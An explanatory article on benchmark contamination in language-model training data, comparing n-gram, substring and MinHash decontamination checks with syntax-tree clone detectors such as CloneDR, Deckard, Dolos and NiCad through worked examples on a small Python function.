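# Can syntax-tree clone detection find rewritten benchmark items in training data that n-gram checks miss?

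## Benchmark contamination, n-gram checks and the four types of code clone

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test items, or copies of them, in a model's training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, which developers use to estimate how well a language model will handle new problems. A model trained on the items can score well by recalling them, so its score overstates how well it handles new ones. Most developers therefore search the training data for benchmark items and remove the documents that match, a step they call decontamination. The usual search looks for runs of identical words, so it misses reworded copies.

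Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. Programmers copy code and then edit the copy, and whoever later fixes a bug in the original has to find the copies too. Engineers have built many tools to find such copies, and some of them compare abstract syntax trees (ASTs), the trees that a parser builds from a program, instead of the program's text. Comparing trees ignores layout and usually names as well. Researchers could run such a tool on training data to look for benchmark items that word matching misses. How well this can work depends partly on the benchmark item, because only some of it is code.

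### What a coding item contains, and how copies get in

An item in a coding benchmark normally consists of a task statement in ordinary language, a correct reference solution, and tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. The model reads the statement and writes a program, and the evaluator runs that program against the tests. HumanEval, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021, has 164 items, each with a Python function header and a short description for the model to complete. MBPP, from the same year, is simpler. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 427 questions that an entry-level programmer could solve, 257 of them in the test set. Item 82, for example, asks for "a function to find the volume of a sphere", and its reference solution is four lines of Python.

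Pretraining data is mostly web text and code, in very large amounts. Post-training data is the much smaller collection of instructions, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning tasks that developers use afterwards. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026) names three ways for benchmark items to enter training data: web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from benchmark problems, and public datasets include evaluation splits.

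There is good evidence for the first and third of these. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of internet text and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of the 24 benchmarks they checked. The rate was up to 40% for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. For public datasets, Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since corrected the error.

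Synthetic data matters most as a source of rewritten copies, which are training items that a person or model derived from a benchmark item by changing its wording, names, layout or code. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) warns that post-training data can absorb benchmark content as paraphrases, translations and augmented samples. It adds that, besides inflating scores, contamination can lead developers to ship a worse model, because they use the same benchmarks to monitor training and choose which checkpoint to keep.

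### How the text checks work

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, where a token is a word, a symbol or a piece of either. A text of *L* tokens has *L* − *n* + 1 of them, one for each position at which a window *n* tokens wide can start. An n-gram check then goes like this:

1. Normalise the benchmark items and the training documents, typically by lowercasing them and collapsing white space.
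2. Split each benchmark item into tokens and slide the window along it, one token at a time.
3. Compute a hash of each window (a short number that stands for its text) and store it in an index that points back to the item.
4. Slide the same window along every training document and look up each hash.
5. Flag the document if enough of its windows match.

Developers disagree on how much n-gram overlap counts as contamination. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks, flags a document that shares a single 13-gram with any test item. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, samples about twenty evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training sample that contains at least half of them. The K2 Team look for a matching 8-gram, extend the match token by token, and score the overlap so that rare n-grams count for more than common ones. They remove documents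 that score 0.85 or higher.

Strict n-gram checks flag a lot of text that nobody copied. *CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, dropped every file that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. The check removed 907 of 404,720 files (0.22%), 380 of them because of a single PHP idiom for partitioning a list. The developers concluded that most of the removals were short generic idioms, but accepted the loss because they preferred recall (the share of true copies that a check flags) to precision (the share of flagged pairs that are true copies). Short task statements cause the same problem. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which covers a business-software platform, reports 46 exact question matches in an audit of one test set. All of them had at most 12 words, and typical ones were titles like "Copy an array".

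Substring matching applies the same check to characters. Xu and colleagues take every 50-character substring of a test item that starts at a word boundary and calculate η, the share of these substrings that occur anywhere in the corpus. They label an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious otherwise. The method needs no tokeniser, which helps when a corpus mixes many languages. For question-answering benchmarks they search for the question only, since an answer may be a single number that appears throughout the corpus.

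MinHash estimates how far two whole sets of n-grams overlap. For the n-gram sets *A* and *B* of two documents, the Jaccard similarity is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of n-grams in both divided by the number in either. Now take a hash function that puts all possible n-grams into a random order, and note which n-gram of each document comes first. The two documents agree on that first n-gram with probability J, because every n-gram in the union is equally likely to come first and only a shared one produces agreement. The pipeline in *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of decontamination for reinforcement-learning data, uses 128 such orderings. The share of agreements among 128 estimates J with a standard error of at most 0.044. A further step, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts documents into buckets by parts of these signatures, so that the program compares only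 the documents that land together.

MinHash works better for removing near-duplicate documents than for finding a short item in a long file. If a file with 1,000 n-grams contains a whole item with 13, the Jaccard similarity J between them is only 0.013.

All three methods are lexical, meaning they compare strings of characters or tokens, so a rewrite that leaves no long stretch of text unchanged defeats them. Translation is the clearest example. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that machine-translated a trillion-token corpus, decontaminated the English source before translating it, on the grounds that a translated benchmark item can evade text matching and still inflate scores.

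### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination procedures that developers had published with nine model releases.

| Release | Developer | Disclosed method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 13-grams |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | substring match |
| Llama 3 | Meta | exact match |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 13-grams |
| Qwen 2.5-Math | Alibaba | 13-grams |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 10-grams |
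| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 13-grams; later steps run only on their hits |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | exact match, substring match, 20-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | Google | n-grams of unstated size; a semantic method without details |

Every named method is lexical, and *n* ranges from 10 to 20 with no apparent consensus. None of the nine mentions MinHash at this stage. Only Google mentions a semantic method, and outsiders cannot tell what it is. The releases in the table are no longer new, but Spiesberger and colleagues note that documentation for later ones either omits decontamination or refers back to the older documents. They also ran several of these procedures on duplicates they had identified by meaning, and few were removed.

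The K2 Team acknowledges that its search will not find benchmark items that have been paraphrased or translated. Consistent with this, about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches it reports in its cleaned data score 0.95 or higher, meaning they are near-exact copies. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two Python benchmarks with more tests, account for 353 and 137 matches. These counts are tiny for a corpus of trillions of tokens, but they would be the same whether the corpus held few rewritten copies of these items or a great many.

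Developers have begun to check post-training data with embedding search, which finds similar texts by comparing the numerical vectors a model assigns to them. According to *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026), an audit of dependencies between models, NVIDIA's Nemotron developers used a small embedding model to drop samples close to HumanEval and MBPP problems. For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA's developers checked post-training data against 30 benchmarks, using two similarity signals to pick out candidates and a language model to judge each one. *Rufus-Air* adds embedding retrieval for mathematics and knowledge benchmarks only, and its developers concede that no filter of this kind can rule out all leakage.

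So the table is already somewhat dated for post-training, where the datasets are small enough to be manageable. Olmo 3's three main post-training sets total about 4.4 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for its main pretraining mix. N-gram checks are still the normal tool for pretraining data, and none of the nine surveyed releases reports a comparison of program structure.

### The four types of code clone

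A code clone is one of two or more code fragments that are the same or similar under a stated definition. Most researchers sort clones into four types. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Training Data Detection in AI Coders*, illustrate them with a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    total = 0
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        total += i
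        i += 1
    return total
```

A Type-1 clone differs from the original only in white space, layout and comments. Here the clone has no spaces around its operators, so `total = 0` becomes `total=0` and `i <= n` becomes `i<=n`.

A Type-2 clone may also change names and literal values. The example renames the two local variables:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    s = 0
    j = 1
    while j <= n:
        s += j
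        j += 1
    return s
```

A Type-3 clone, or near-miss clone, also has statements added, removed or altered. Li and colleagues, for example, insert the line `print("Sum finished")` before the original's `return`.

A Type-4 clone does the same job with different code, and researchers also call it a semantic clone. The loop gives way to a formula:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
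```

Even in this textbook case, the two functions don't do exactly the same job. For *n* = −3, the loop never runs and the first function returns 0, while the formula gives 3. They agree for every whole number from −1 upwards, which covers the inputs a test for this task would normally use.

The first three types come from a 2002 experiment reported in *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools* (Bellon, Koschke and colleagues, 2007). The experiment compared six clone detectors on eight C and Java programs, and the people who had built the detectors needed to agree on what counted as a clone. Type 1 is an exact copy apart from white space and comments, and Type 2 is a syntactically identical copy with changed identifiers. Bellon and colleagues considered both definitions precise, but they called the definition of Type 3 vague because nobody had agreed on a measure of similarity.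 They put into Type 3 every reported clone that was neither Type 1 nor Type 2, and a human judge then decided which of these were real. They left out semantic clones because detecting them is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every pair of programs.

Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, put semantic clones in their own category, Type IV, which covers fragments that perform the same computation through different syntax. They also let literals vary in Type II, where Bellon's group had mentioned only identifiers. They write that the definition of a clone almost always depends on the detector's algorithm and thresholds, and they cite an experiment in which three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones that a tool had reported.

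The border between Type 3 and Type 4 is a convention, then, and it can be moved. Li and colleagues grade Type-3 changes by the ratio of unchanged lines to total lines, and they test ratios of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Suppose somebody rewrites the running example with a `for` loop:

```python
def sum_n(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

The rewrite keeps four of the original's seven lines, a ratio of 0.57. If the minimum ratio for a Type-3 clone is 0.5, the rewrite is Type-3, but if the minimum is 0.7, it has to be Type-4. Dividing by the new version's five lines gives a ratio of 0.8, which passes both minimums. Classifications also differ between authors. The *State of the Art Report on Clone Detection* compares three literature reviews and counts three clone types in Bellon's paper, four in Roy and Cordy's, and nine in a 2013 review. A detector's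 reported recall for "Type-3 clones" therefore depends on how its makers define that type.

### How many 13-grams survive a rewrite

The running example is short enough to put through a 13-gram check by hand. Python's lexer splits the loop version into 25 tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation: six in the header, three in each of the two assignments, five in the `while` line, three in each of the two additions and two in the `return`. It therefore has 25 − 13 + 1 = 13 different 13-grams.

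| Version | Tokens | Original 13-grams still present |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (spacing) | 25 | 13 of 13 |
| Type-2 (two variables renamed) | 25 | 0 of 13 |
| Type-3 (one line added) | 29 | 11 of 13 |
| Type-4 (formula) | 16 | 0 of 13 |

Renaming `total` and `i` changes only seven tokens, but they are so close together that the longest unchanged stretch is the six-token header, `def sum_n(n):`. Every window of seven or more tokens includes a changed name, so 8-gram and 13-gram checks both find no match. A 5-gram check would still find two matches, both inside the header, but it would find the same two in any unrelated function with that header. A 50-character substring check also fails, because the longest unchanged stretch is 18 characters with four-space indents.

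The added `print` line disrupts the match much less because it falls near the end of the function and breaks only the two windows that reach the `return`. A filter that acts on a single shared 13-gram still catches the copy, but MinHash may miss it. The Type-3 version has 17 windows in total and shares 11 with the original, out of 19 distinct windows across the two. J is therefore 11/19, or about 0.58, which is below the 0.8 cut-off in the MinHash baseline that Spiesberger and colleagues tried.

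The numbering of the clone types therefore does not indicate how hard they are for an n-gram check to find. In this example, the check easily finds a Type-3 copy but misses a Type-2 copy. The result depends on the spacing of the edits, because the check fails when no unchanged stretch reaches *n* tokens. Names recur every few tokens in ordinary code, so consistent renaming is about the easiest way to evade the check. A syntax-tree comparison that ignores names would find the Type-2 copy identical to the original, which is the main reason to expect it to find some copies that n-gram checks miss.

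In practice, an n-gram check that counts words may split code on white space instead. The original then has 20 words, but the Type-1 copy, with its spaces closed up, has only 10. That is too few for even one 13-gram, so reformatting alone can hide a short function. Short fragments are also difficult for clone detectors. Roy and Cordy report that studies with the token-based detector CCFinder treat 30 tokens as a reasonable minimum size for a clone, and a function of 25 tokens falls below it. Many solutions to entry-level problems are about this short.

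### Copied tasks and copied solutions

A benchmark item includes a task statement as well as a solution, and someone can reword the statement while leaving the solution unchanged. "Add up the whole numbers from 1 to n" might become "Given a positive integer, return the total of all integers up to and including it". An n-gram check on the statement finds no match. A syntax-tree detector cannot compare the statements, because a Python parser cannot build a tree from an English sentence. The detector can still find the copy if the training document also contains the reference solution with renamed variables, but probably not if the reworded statement appears with an independently written program.

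Published checks often cover only the question or only the code in a benchmark item. *Tmax* (2026), a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, compared its task descriptions with those of the benchmarks and found no overlap. The *CIDR* check compared source files with benchmark solutions. The *1C:Enterprise* audit checked questions and code separately. It flagged 22.83% of one test set, of which 14.15 percentage points matched on the code alone, 6.60 on the question alone and 2.08 on both.

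A training item can also reveal a test task without being a copy of anything. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, whoever wrote it. Roy and Cordy similarly allow that two programmers may write Type-4 clones independently. One duplicate from Olmo 3's pretraining data is a one-line C or C++ function for the volume of a sphere, which the pipeline matched to MBPP item 82 as equivalent. It shares no 13-gram with the Python solution. It also returns only three quarters of the correct volume, because `4/3` in C is integer division and equals 1. The function is no evidence that anyone copied MBPP's solution, but a model trained on it has still been exposed to the task.

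## How syntax-tree clone detectors work

Syntax-tree detectors differ in how they score the similarity of two trees and in how they avoid comparing every pair of code fragments.

### From source text to a normalised tree

A lexer first splits the source text into tokens and drops the comments. A parser then uses the language's grammar to group the tokens into expressions, statements and functions. Its output is a concrete syntax tree, or parse tree, which has a node for every token, including brackets and semicolons. Removing the nodes that add no information gives the abstract syntax tree (AST). For example, the source text `n * (n + 1) // 2` needs brackets to show that the addition comes first, but in the AST the addition is already a child of the multiplication, so the brackets are unnecessary.

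Most detectors then normalise the tree by replacing every name with one placeholder and every literal value with another. The loop version of `sum_n` becomes a tree of 20 nodes, shown here in a slightly simpler form than Python's own parser would build:

```
Function
├─ Parameter
├─ Assign
│  ├─ Name
│  └─ Literal
├─ Assign
│  ├─ Name
│  └─ Literal
├─ While
│  ├─ LessOrEqual
│  │  ├─ Name
│  │  └─ Name
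│  ├─ AddAssign
│  │  ├─ Name
│  │  └─ Name
│  └─ AddAssign
│     ├─ Name
│     └─ Literal
└─ Return
   └─ Name
```

Reformatting the function or renaming its variables leaves this tree unchanged. Operators survive as node types, so `AddAssign` stands for `+=`.

Replacing identifiers with placeholders discards information, and how much depends on the renaming scheme. Cordy and Roy's *The NiCad Clone Detector* describes two schemes. Blind renaming turns every identifier into `X`, so `total += i` and `i += total` become the same line. Consistent renaming gives each name its own numbered placeholder, so the two lines stay different. Neither scheme preserves the names of library functions. If the detector treats those names like any other identifier, `return max(nums)` and `return min(nums)` have the same normalised tree, although they solve different tasks. Solutions to entry-level problems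 are often little more than one such call.

The code also has to parse. Jiang, Misherghi and colleagues (2007), in *DECKARD*, ran two tree-based detectors on the roughly 8,500 Java files of a standard development kit. Their own tool failed to parse 2 files, and an older one failed on 81. Those were complete files from a finished product, and code pasted into a web page or forum answer is more likely to be cut off or contain errors.

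Two more programs help to show how the methods behave. One is the near-miss copy of `sum_n` with the line `print("Sum finished")` before the `return`. The extra line adds a `Call`, a `Name` and a `Literal`, which makes 23 nodes. The other computes a factorial:

```python
def factorial(n):
    total = 1
    i = 1
    while i <= n:
        total *= i
        i += 1
    return total
```

Anyone could write the factorial function without having seen `sum_n`, and it solves a different task. Yet its normalised tree differs from the original in only one node, where `MultiplyAssign` replaces the first `AddAssign`. The starting value also changes from 0 to 1, but both values become the same placeholder. A contamination check should flag the copy with the `print` line and ignore the factorial.

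### Tree edit distance

The tree edit distance between two trees is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one into the other. Jiang and colleagues define a clone pair as two fragments whose tree edit distance is below a chosen threshold.

A program can compute the distance by recursion. Let *F* and *G* be two ordered rows of trees, and let *v* and *w* be the roots of the last tree in each row. The program has three ways to deal with *v* and *w*:

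- delete *v*, which costs 1 and leaves its children in its place;
- insert *w*, which costs 1 and leaves the children of *w* still to match;
- match *v* with *w*, which costs 0 if their labels agree and 1 if not, and then solve separately for what lies under the two nodes and what lies to their left.

The tree edit distance is the smallest of the three totals. The program stores the distance for each pair of parts from the two trees so that it never calculates the same one twice. *OpenClassGen* (2025), a corpus of Python classes, uses an algorithm called APTED, which looks for the order of comparing parts that needs the fewest calculations.

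To compare scores across programs of different sizes, researchers usually convert the distance into a similarity. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, give the standard formula, known as TSED:

TSED = max(1 − Δ / max(|*T*₁|, |*T*₂|), 0),

where Δ is the edit distance and |*T*| the number of nodes in a tree. *OpenClassGen* normalises in the same way. A score of 1 means identical trees.

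For the copy with the `print` line, Δ is 3 and the score is 1 − 3/23, or 0.87. For the factorial, Δ is 1 and the score is 0.95. The unrelated function scores higher than the copy, so any threshold low enough to flag the copy also flags the factorial. *Code Roulette* (2025), which uses TSED to compare programs written by language models, notes more generally that programs with similar structure may behave differently. Seven-line functions for different tasks can easily score this high, though longer programs rarely would.

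The method is also slow. Jiang and colleagues report that the time for one comparison is proportional to |*T*₁| × |*T*₂| × *d*₁ × *d*₂, where |*T*| is the number of nodes in a tree and *d* is its depth or its number of leaves, whichever is smaller. Comparing two 20-node trees with four levels takes on the order of 6,400 steps, while two 1,000-node trees with 20 levels take on the order of 400 million.

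The number of comparisons is a separate problem. A million functions form about 500 billion pairs, and checking only HumanEval's 164 solutions against them still takes 164 million comparisons. A size filter can rule out some pairs without comparing the trees. Each insertion or deletion changes a tree's size by one node, so the distance between two trees is at least their difference in size. The formula version of `sum_n` has 10 nodes and the loop version has 20, so their score cannot exceed 0.5, and a detector with a higher threshold can skip the pair.

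### Subtree hashing

Ira Baxter and colleagues published a much cheaper method in 1998, and Baxter's company, Semantic Designs, turned it into a tool called CloneDR. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a hash for every subtree above a minimum size, ignoring the leaves that hold names, and put subtrees with equal hashes in the same bucket.
2. Compare the subtrees within each bucket in pairs and keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
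3. Look for runs of neighbouring statements that match, since programmers often copy several statements without the block around them.
4. Move from each matching pair to the two parent nodes and compare those subtrees as well, so that small matches can grow into larger near-miss clones.

The similarity of two subtrees is

similarity = 2*S* / (2*S* + *L* + *R*),

where *S* is the number of nodes they share, and *L* and *R* are the numbers found only in the first and only in the second. The denominator is just the total number of nodes in both. The copy with the `print` line has *S* = 20, *L* = 0 and *R* = 3, which gives 40/43, or 0.93. The factorial has *S* = 19 and *L* = *R* = 1, which gives 0.95, so on this measure too it looks closer than the copy.

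The buckets can correct this. The `print` line changes the hash of the whole function, so the original and the copy go into different buckets. Their `while` loops are identical 10-node subtrees and share a bucket, so the detector starts from that match and moves up the tree to compare the functions. The factorial shares no subtree of more than three nodes with the original, so if the minimum size is four nodes or more, the detector finds no match and never compares the two functions. The minimum size separates copy from non-copy here, which the similarity threshold cannot do.

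The threshold limits the share of the combined nodes that may differ. At 0.95, two 20-node trees may differ in only two of their 40 combined nodes, so one extra statement is often too much for a short function. Semantic Designs' *Natural CloneDR™ Clone Detector and Reporter, Version 2.2.17* shows a run over 635,525 lines of code with a threshold of 95% and a minimum size of 18 lines. The run found 1,749 sets of clones, 1,234 of them near-misses. Those settings suit maintainers, who want to find long stretches of code worth merging. The same settings would miss the copy with the `print` line because that copy is both too different and too short.

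According to Jiang and colleagues, the worst-case time grows with *n*²/*B*, where *n* is the number of tree nodes and *B* the number of buckets. Doubling the code quadruples the work if *B* stays fixed, but only doubles it if *B* also doubles and the subtrees spread evenly over the buckets.

In real code, generic subtrees such as `i += 1` pile up in a few buckets. By default, the clone detector documented in Qt's *C++CloneDetection* ignores any bucket with more than 2,000 subtrees. A bucket of that size holds about two million pairs. The limit keeps the running time under control, but it can also make the tool miss a benchmark solution whose code is very common.

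### Counting node types

Deckard, Jiang and colleagues' tool, replaces each tree with a list that counts how often each node type occurs in it. The tool works up from the leaves, adding the lists of a node's children and then counting the node itself, so one pass produces a list for every subtree. Similar trees have similar lists, and lists are much faster to compare than trees.

The counts for the three example functions are as follows.

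| Node type | `sum_n` | Copy with `print` | Factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Literal | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Assign | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AddAssign | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| MultiplyAssign | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Call | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function, Parameter, While, LessOrEqual, Return (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Distance from `sum_n`** | 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 |

The distance is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between counts. The copy differs by one in three counts, so its distance is √3, and the factorial differs by one in two counts, so its distance is √2.

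A small edit distance guarantees a small distance between the lists, because inserting or deleting a node changes one count by one and relabelling a node changes two. The reverse does not hold, because the lists don't record where each node is in the tree. For example, swapping the two lines inside the loop of `sum_n` makes `i` go up before the addition, so the function wrongly adds the numbers from 2 to *n* + 1. The new tree is two edits away from the original, but its counts are identical, so Deckard's distance is zero. Jiang and colleagues describe richer lists that count small patterns of connected nodes, which would detect some of these differences, but the tool they built counts single nodes.

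Deckard avoids comparing all pairs by means of locality-sensitive hashing, the technique that MinHash pipelines use to sort documents into buckets. Here the hash of a list *x* is

*h*(*x*) = ⌊(*a* · *x* + *b*) / *w*⌋,

where *a* is a random direction, *b* a random offset and *w* a fixed width. Geometrically, the function projects each list onto a random line, cuts the line into segments of width *w* and returns the number of the segment. Lists that lie close together usually fall into the same segment. The tool repeats this with many random lines and measures exact distances only between lists that collide.

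Users set a similarity *s* like the one in CloneDR, and Deckard converts it into a maximum distance of √(2(1 − *s*) × size), where size is the node count of the smaller fragment. For 20 nodes, a similarity of 0.95 gives a limit of 1.41, which excludes the copy with the `print` line. A similarity of 0.90 gives a limit of 2, so Deckard would report both the copy and the factorial. Because the limit depends on size, Deckard first sorts the lists into overlapping groups of similar size and searches each group with its own limit.

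The minimum fragment size matters just as much for benchmark items. Jiang and colleagues set the tool to ignore fragments under 30 tokens in some runs and under 50 in others. `sum_n` has 25 tokens, so both settings would have excluded it.

Search time grows roughly as *n* to the power 1 + *ρ*, where *n* is now the number of lists. The value of *ρ* is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the user allows looser matches. With *ρ* at one half, searching a million lists takes on the order of a billion steps, instead of the trillion needed to compare all pairs. Deckard searched the 2.4 million lines of the Java development kit in about 15 minutes on a workstation of the time.

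### Flattening the tree into a sequence

Dolos is a plagiarism checker for programming courses from Ghent University. Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, describe its second version. It parses each file with tree-sitter, a parser generator with grammars for more than 130 languages, and masks identifiers, the contents of strings, and comments. It then writes the tree out as a flat sequence of tokens. For the simplified tree of `sum_n`, read from the top down and from left to right, the sequence is:

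```
Function Parameter Assign Name Literal Assign Name Literal
While LessOrEqual Name Name AddAssign Name Name
AddAssign Name Literal Return Name
```

From here on, Dolos does n-gram matching with runs of *k* tokens. It hashes the runs, keeps a sample of the hashes as the file's fingerprints, and scores two files by the fingerprints they share. It differs from an ordinary n-gram check by taking its tokens from the syntax tree instead of the text. Dolos keeps the concrete tree, including brackets, so its real sequences are longer than this one.

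The renamed `sum_n` shares no 13-gram with the original as text, but it shares all 20 − 13 + 1 = 8 in the tree sequence. The copy with the `print` line shares 6. The factorial shares none, because its one changed token is at position 13, which is part of every 13-gram. In this example, matching runs of tree tokens ranks the copy as more similar to the original than the factorial is, while edit distance and node counts rank the factorial as more similar.

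That match succeeded, however, because the `print` line comes just after the loop. If it came just before the loop, it would split the sequence into pieces of 8 and 12 tokens, and no 13-gram would match. Replacing the `while` loop with a `for` loop would also prevent a match, since the longest remaining run is the first five tokens. Matching on tree tokens therefore has the same weakness as matching on words, except that renaming no longer counts as a change.

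The sampling method, called winnowing, slides a window across the hashes and keeps the lowest hash in each window. If a window covers *w* hashes, any shared run of at least *w* + *k* − 1 tokens always leaves a common fingerprint. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) applies the same method to the words of research papers, with *k* = 7 and windows of 6. With these settings, winnowing detects every shared run of at least 12 words and shrinks the database by a factor of about 3.6. The project also discards 7-grams that occur in papers by at least four unconnected sets of authors, which removes stock phrases much as Qt's limit removes generic subtrees.

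Dolos automatically sets the threshold for flagging a pair as suspicious. It plots the distribution of each file's similarity to its nearest neighbour, which should have two humps, one at low similarity for independent work and one at high similarity for copies. The threshold goes where the humps cross. This method assumes that all the files answer the same assignment. Files in a training corpus solve unrelated problems, so anyone using Dolos on a corpus would have to set the threshold another way.

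Maertens and colleagues report that Dolos's processing time grows in proportion to the total length of the files but with the square of their number, and that it becomes noticeably slow above 1,000 files. Comparing pairs of files takes most of that time. Swierzy's *dolospy* (2026) reimplements the algorithm in C++ and makes indexing 8 times faster and reporting 10,000 times faster.

A search for benchmark items can store the fingerprints in an index and look up only those of the benchmark solutions, so it doesn't need to compare every pair. *Patterns of Text Reuse* uses this method to check the 500 to 1,000 papers that arrive each day against the whole collection in under a minute.

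### Learned tree encoders

Neural detectors learn from examples which differences to ignore, whereas methods based on hashes, counts and sequences use fixed rules. ASTNN, which Jian Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, first cuts the AST into small trees, roughly one for each statement, so `sum_n` yields about seven. A network turns each small tree into a vector by combining the vectors of its nodes from the leaves upwards. A second network processes the statement vectors in order, forwards and backwards, and merges them into a single vector for the whole fragment. To compare two fragments, the model takes the difference between their vectors and outputs a probability that they are clones, and the threshold is a cut-off on that probability.

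An AST shows how code nests, but it does not directly show which statement runs next or where a variable gets its value. In 2020, Wenhan Wang and colleagues added this information with the flow-augmented AST, which adds links to the ordinary tree, for example from a loop's condition to its body and from one use of a variable to the next. A graph neural network passes information along the links of the resulting graph before it computes a vector. In `sum_n`, the added links connect the `i` in the condition with the `i` that the loop increases, a connection that blind renaming removes.

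The differences these models ignore depend on their training pairs. ASTNN takes identifiers as input along with node types, so names can influence its output. More importantly, researchers often train and test such models on datasets where two programs count as clones if they solve the same programming problem. A model trained this way learns to recognise a shared task, so it may flag two solutions that people wrote independently. A match is therefore weaker evidence of copying.

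The amount of computation depends on the design. ASTNN encodes each fragment once, so encoding time grows in proportion to the number of fragments, and only the small final comparison has to run on every pair. One of the networks that Wang's group used, a graph matching network, processes both programs together, so each program's vector depends on the other program. The vectors can't be computed in advance, and every pair needs a full run of the network. Such a model could be practical on a large corpus only after a faster method had narrowed down the candidates.

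### NiCad and CodeBLEU

Two tools often appear alongside tree-based detectors although they use trees for only part of the work. NiCad uses a parser to tidy the code and then compares lines of text. It first extracts every function or block, removes the comments and prints the code again in a standard layout, so that differences in formatting disappear. It may then rename identifiers. Finally it finds the longest common subsequence of two fragments, which is the longest list of lines that occur in both in the same order. Lines outside that list are unique to their fragment, and Roy and Cordy, in *NICAD*, calculate their share for each fragment:

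unique percentage = 100 × unique lines / total lines.

The two fragments count as clones if both percentages stay within the threshold. With the default of 30%, the copy with the `print` line passes, since it has one unique line out of eight and the original has none. The version with a `for` loop fails because, after blind renaming, it shares four of the original's seven lines, leaving 43% of the original unique. If NiCad renames identifiers but not numbers, the factorial passes, with two unique lines out of seven (29%) on each side. Lowering the threshold to 20% would exclude the factorial and keep the copy.

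These percentages depend on how NiCad prints the code. Roy and Cordy put each part of a C `for` header on its own line, so `for (i=0; i<10; i++)` and `for (i=1; i<10; i++)` match on three lines out of four. If each header were printed on a single line, the two would not match at all.

NiCad's treatment of names has changed over the years. The original method did not aim to find renamed clones, and the 2011 version did no renaming unless the user asked for it. *Open NiCad* (Cordy and Roy, 2024) lists blind renaming with a 30% threshold as the default. Results for "NiCad" from different years may therefore come from quite different detectors. The 2011 sample configuration also sets a minimum size of five lines, which would exclude the four-line solution to MBPP's sphere-volume item.

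Comparing all pairs of fragments takes time that grows with the square of their number, so NiCad skips pairs whose lengths differ too much to count as clones. It can also compare new fragments with only the first member of each clone group it has found, though this may miss a few clones. On an 11,000-line election program with 125 functions, Roy and Cordy counted 15,500 potential comparisons. NiCad made 139 of them when looking for exact matches and 581 at the 30% threshold. A companion program, NiCadCross, reports only fragments of one system that recur in another, as a search for benchmark solutions in a training corpus requires.

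CodeBLEU grades generated code against a reference solution. Ebrahim and Joy describe the score as a weighted sum of four parts: n-gram overlap, n-gram overlap with extra weight on keywords, AST match, and agreement in how data flows between variables. The AST part is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the generated code, ignoring names.

The simplified tree of `sum_n` has eight subtrees with more than one node. The copy with the `print` line contains seven of them, because the extra statement alters only the tree for the whole function. The factorial contains five, because its changed operator lies deeper and alters the subtree immediately around it as well as those for the loop and the whole function. This part of the score therefore does rank the copy above the factorial, but again because of where the changes happen to fall.

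With equal weights, subtree matching contributes only a quarter of the CodeBLEU score. Both n-gram parts compare identifier names, so renaming lowers the score even when the trees are identical. CodeBLEU has no built-in threshold for calling two programs copies and no index for finding candidates, so anyone searching a corpus with it would have to choose a cut-off and score every pair.

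## Which rewrites leave the syntax tree intact

Type-1 and Type-2 clones can differ from the original only in layout, comments, names and literal values, all of which a normalised syntax tree leaves out. A detector that flags equal normalised trees therefore finds every such clone that parses and exceeds the tool's minimum size. It can miss any rewrite that changes the tree, even if the new program behaves identically.

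Python has two exceptions to the rule that layout and comments don't affect the syntax tree. Indentation is part of the grammar, so a copy that lost its indentation on a web page will not parse. Docstrings, the quoted descriptions at the top of a function, look like comments, but the parser keeps them as statements. HumanEval puts its task descriptions in docstrings, so a copy without the description has two fewer nodes than the original.

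According to the Python documentation's *ast* page, `ast.compare` checks whether two trees are equal and by default ignores line and column positions, so it treats a reformatted copy as equal to the original. It does compare names, which Python stores inside the nodes, so to match a renamed copy a detector has to replace the names before calling it.

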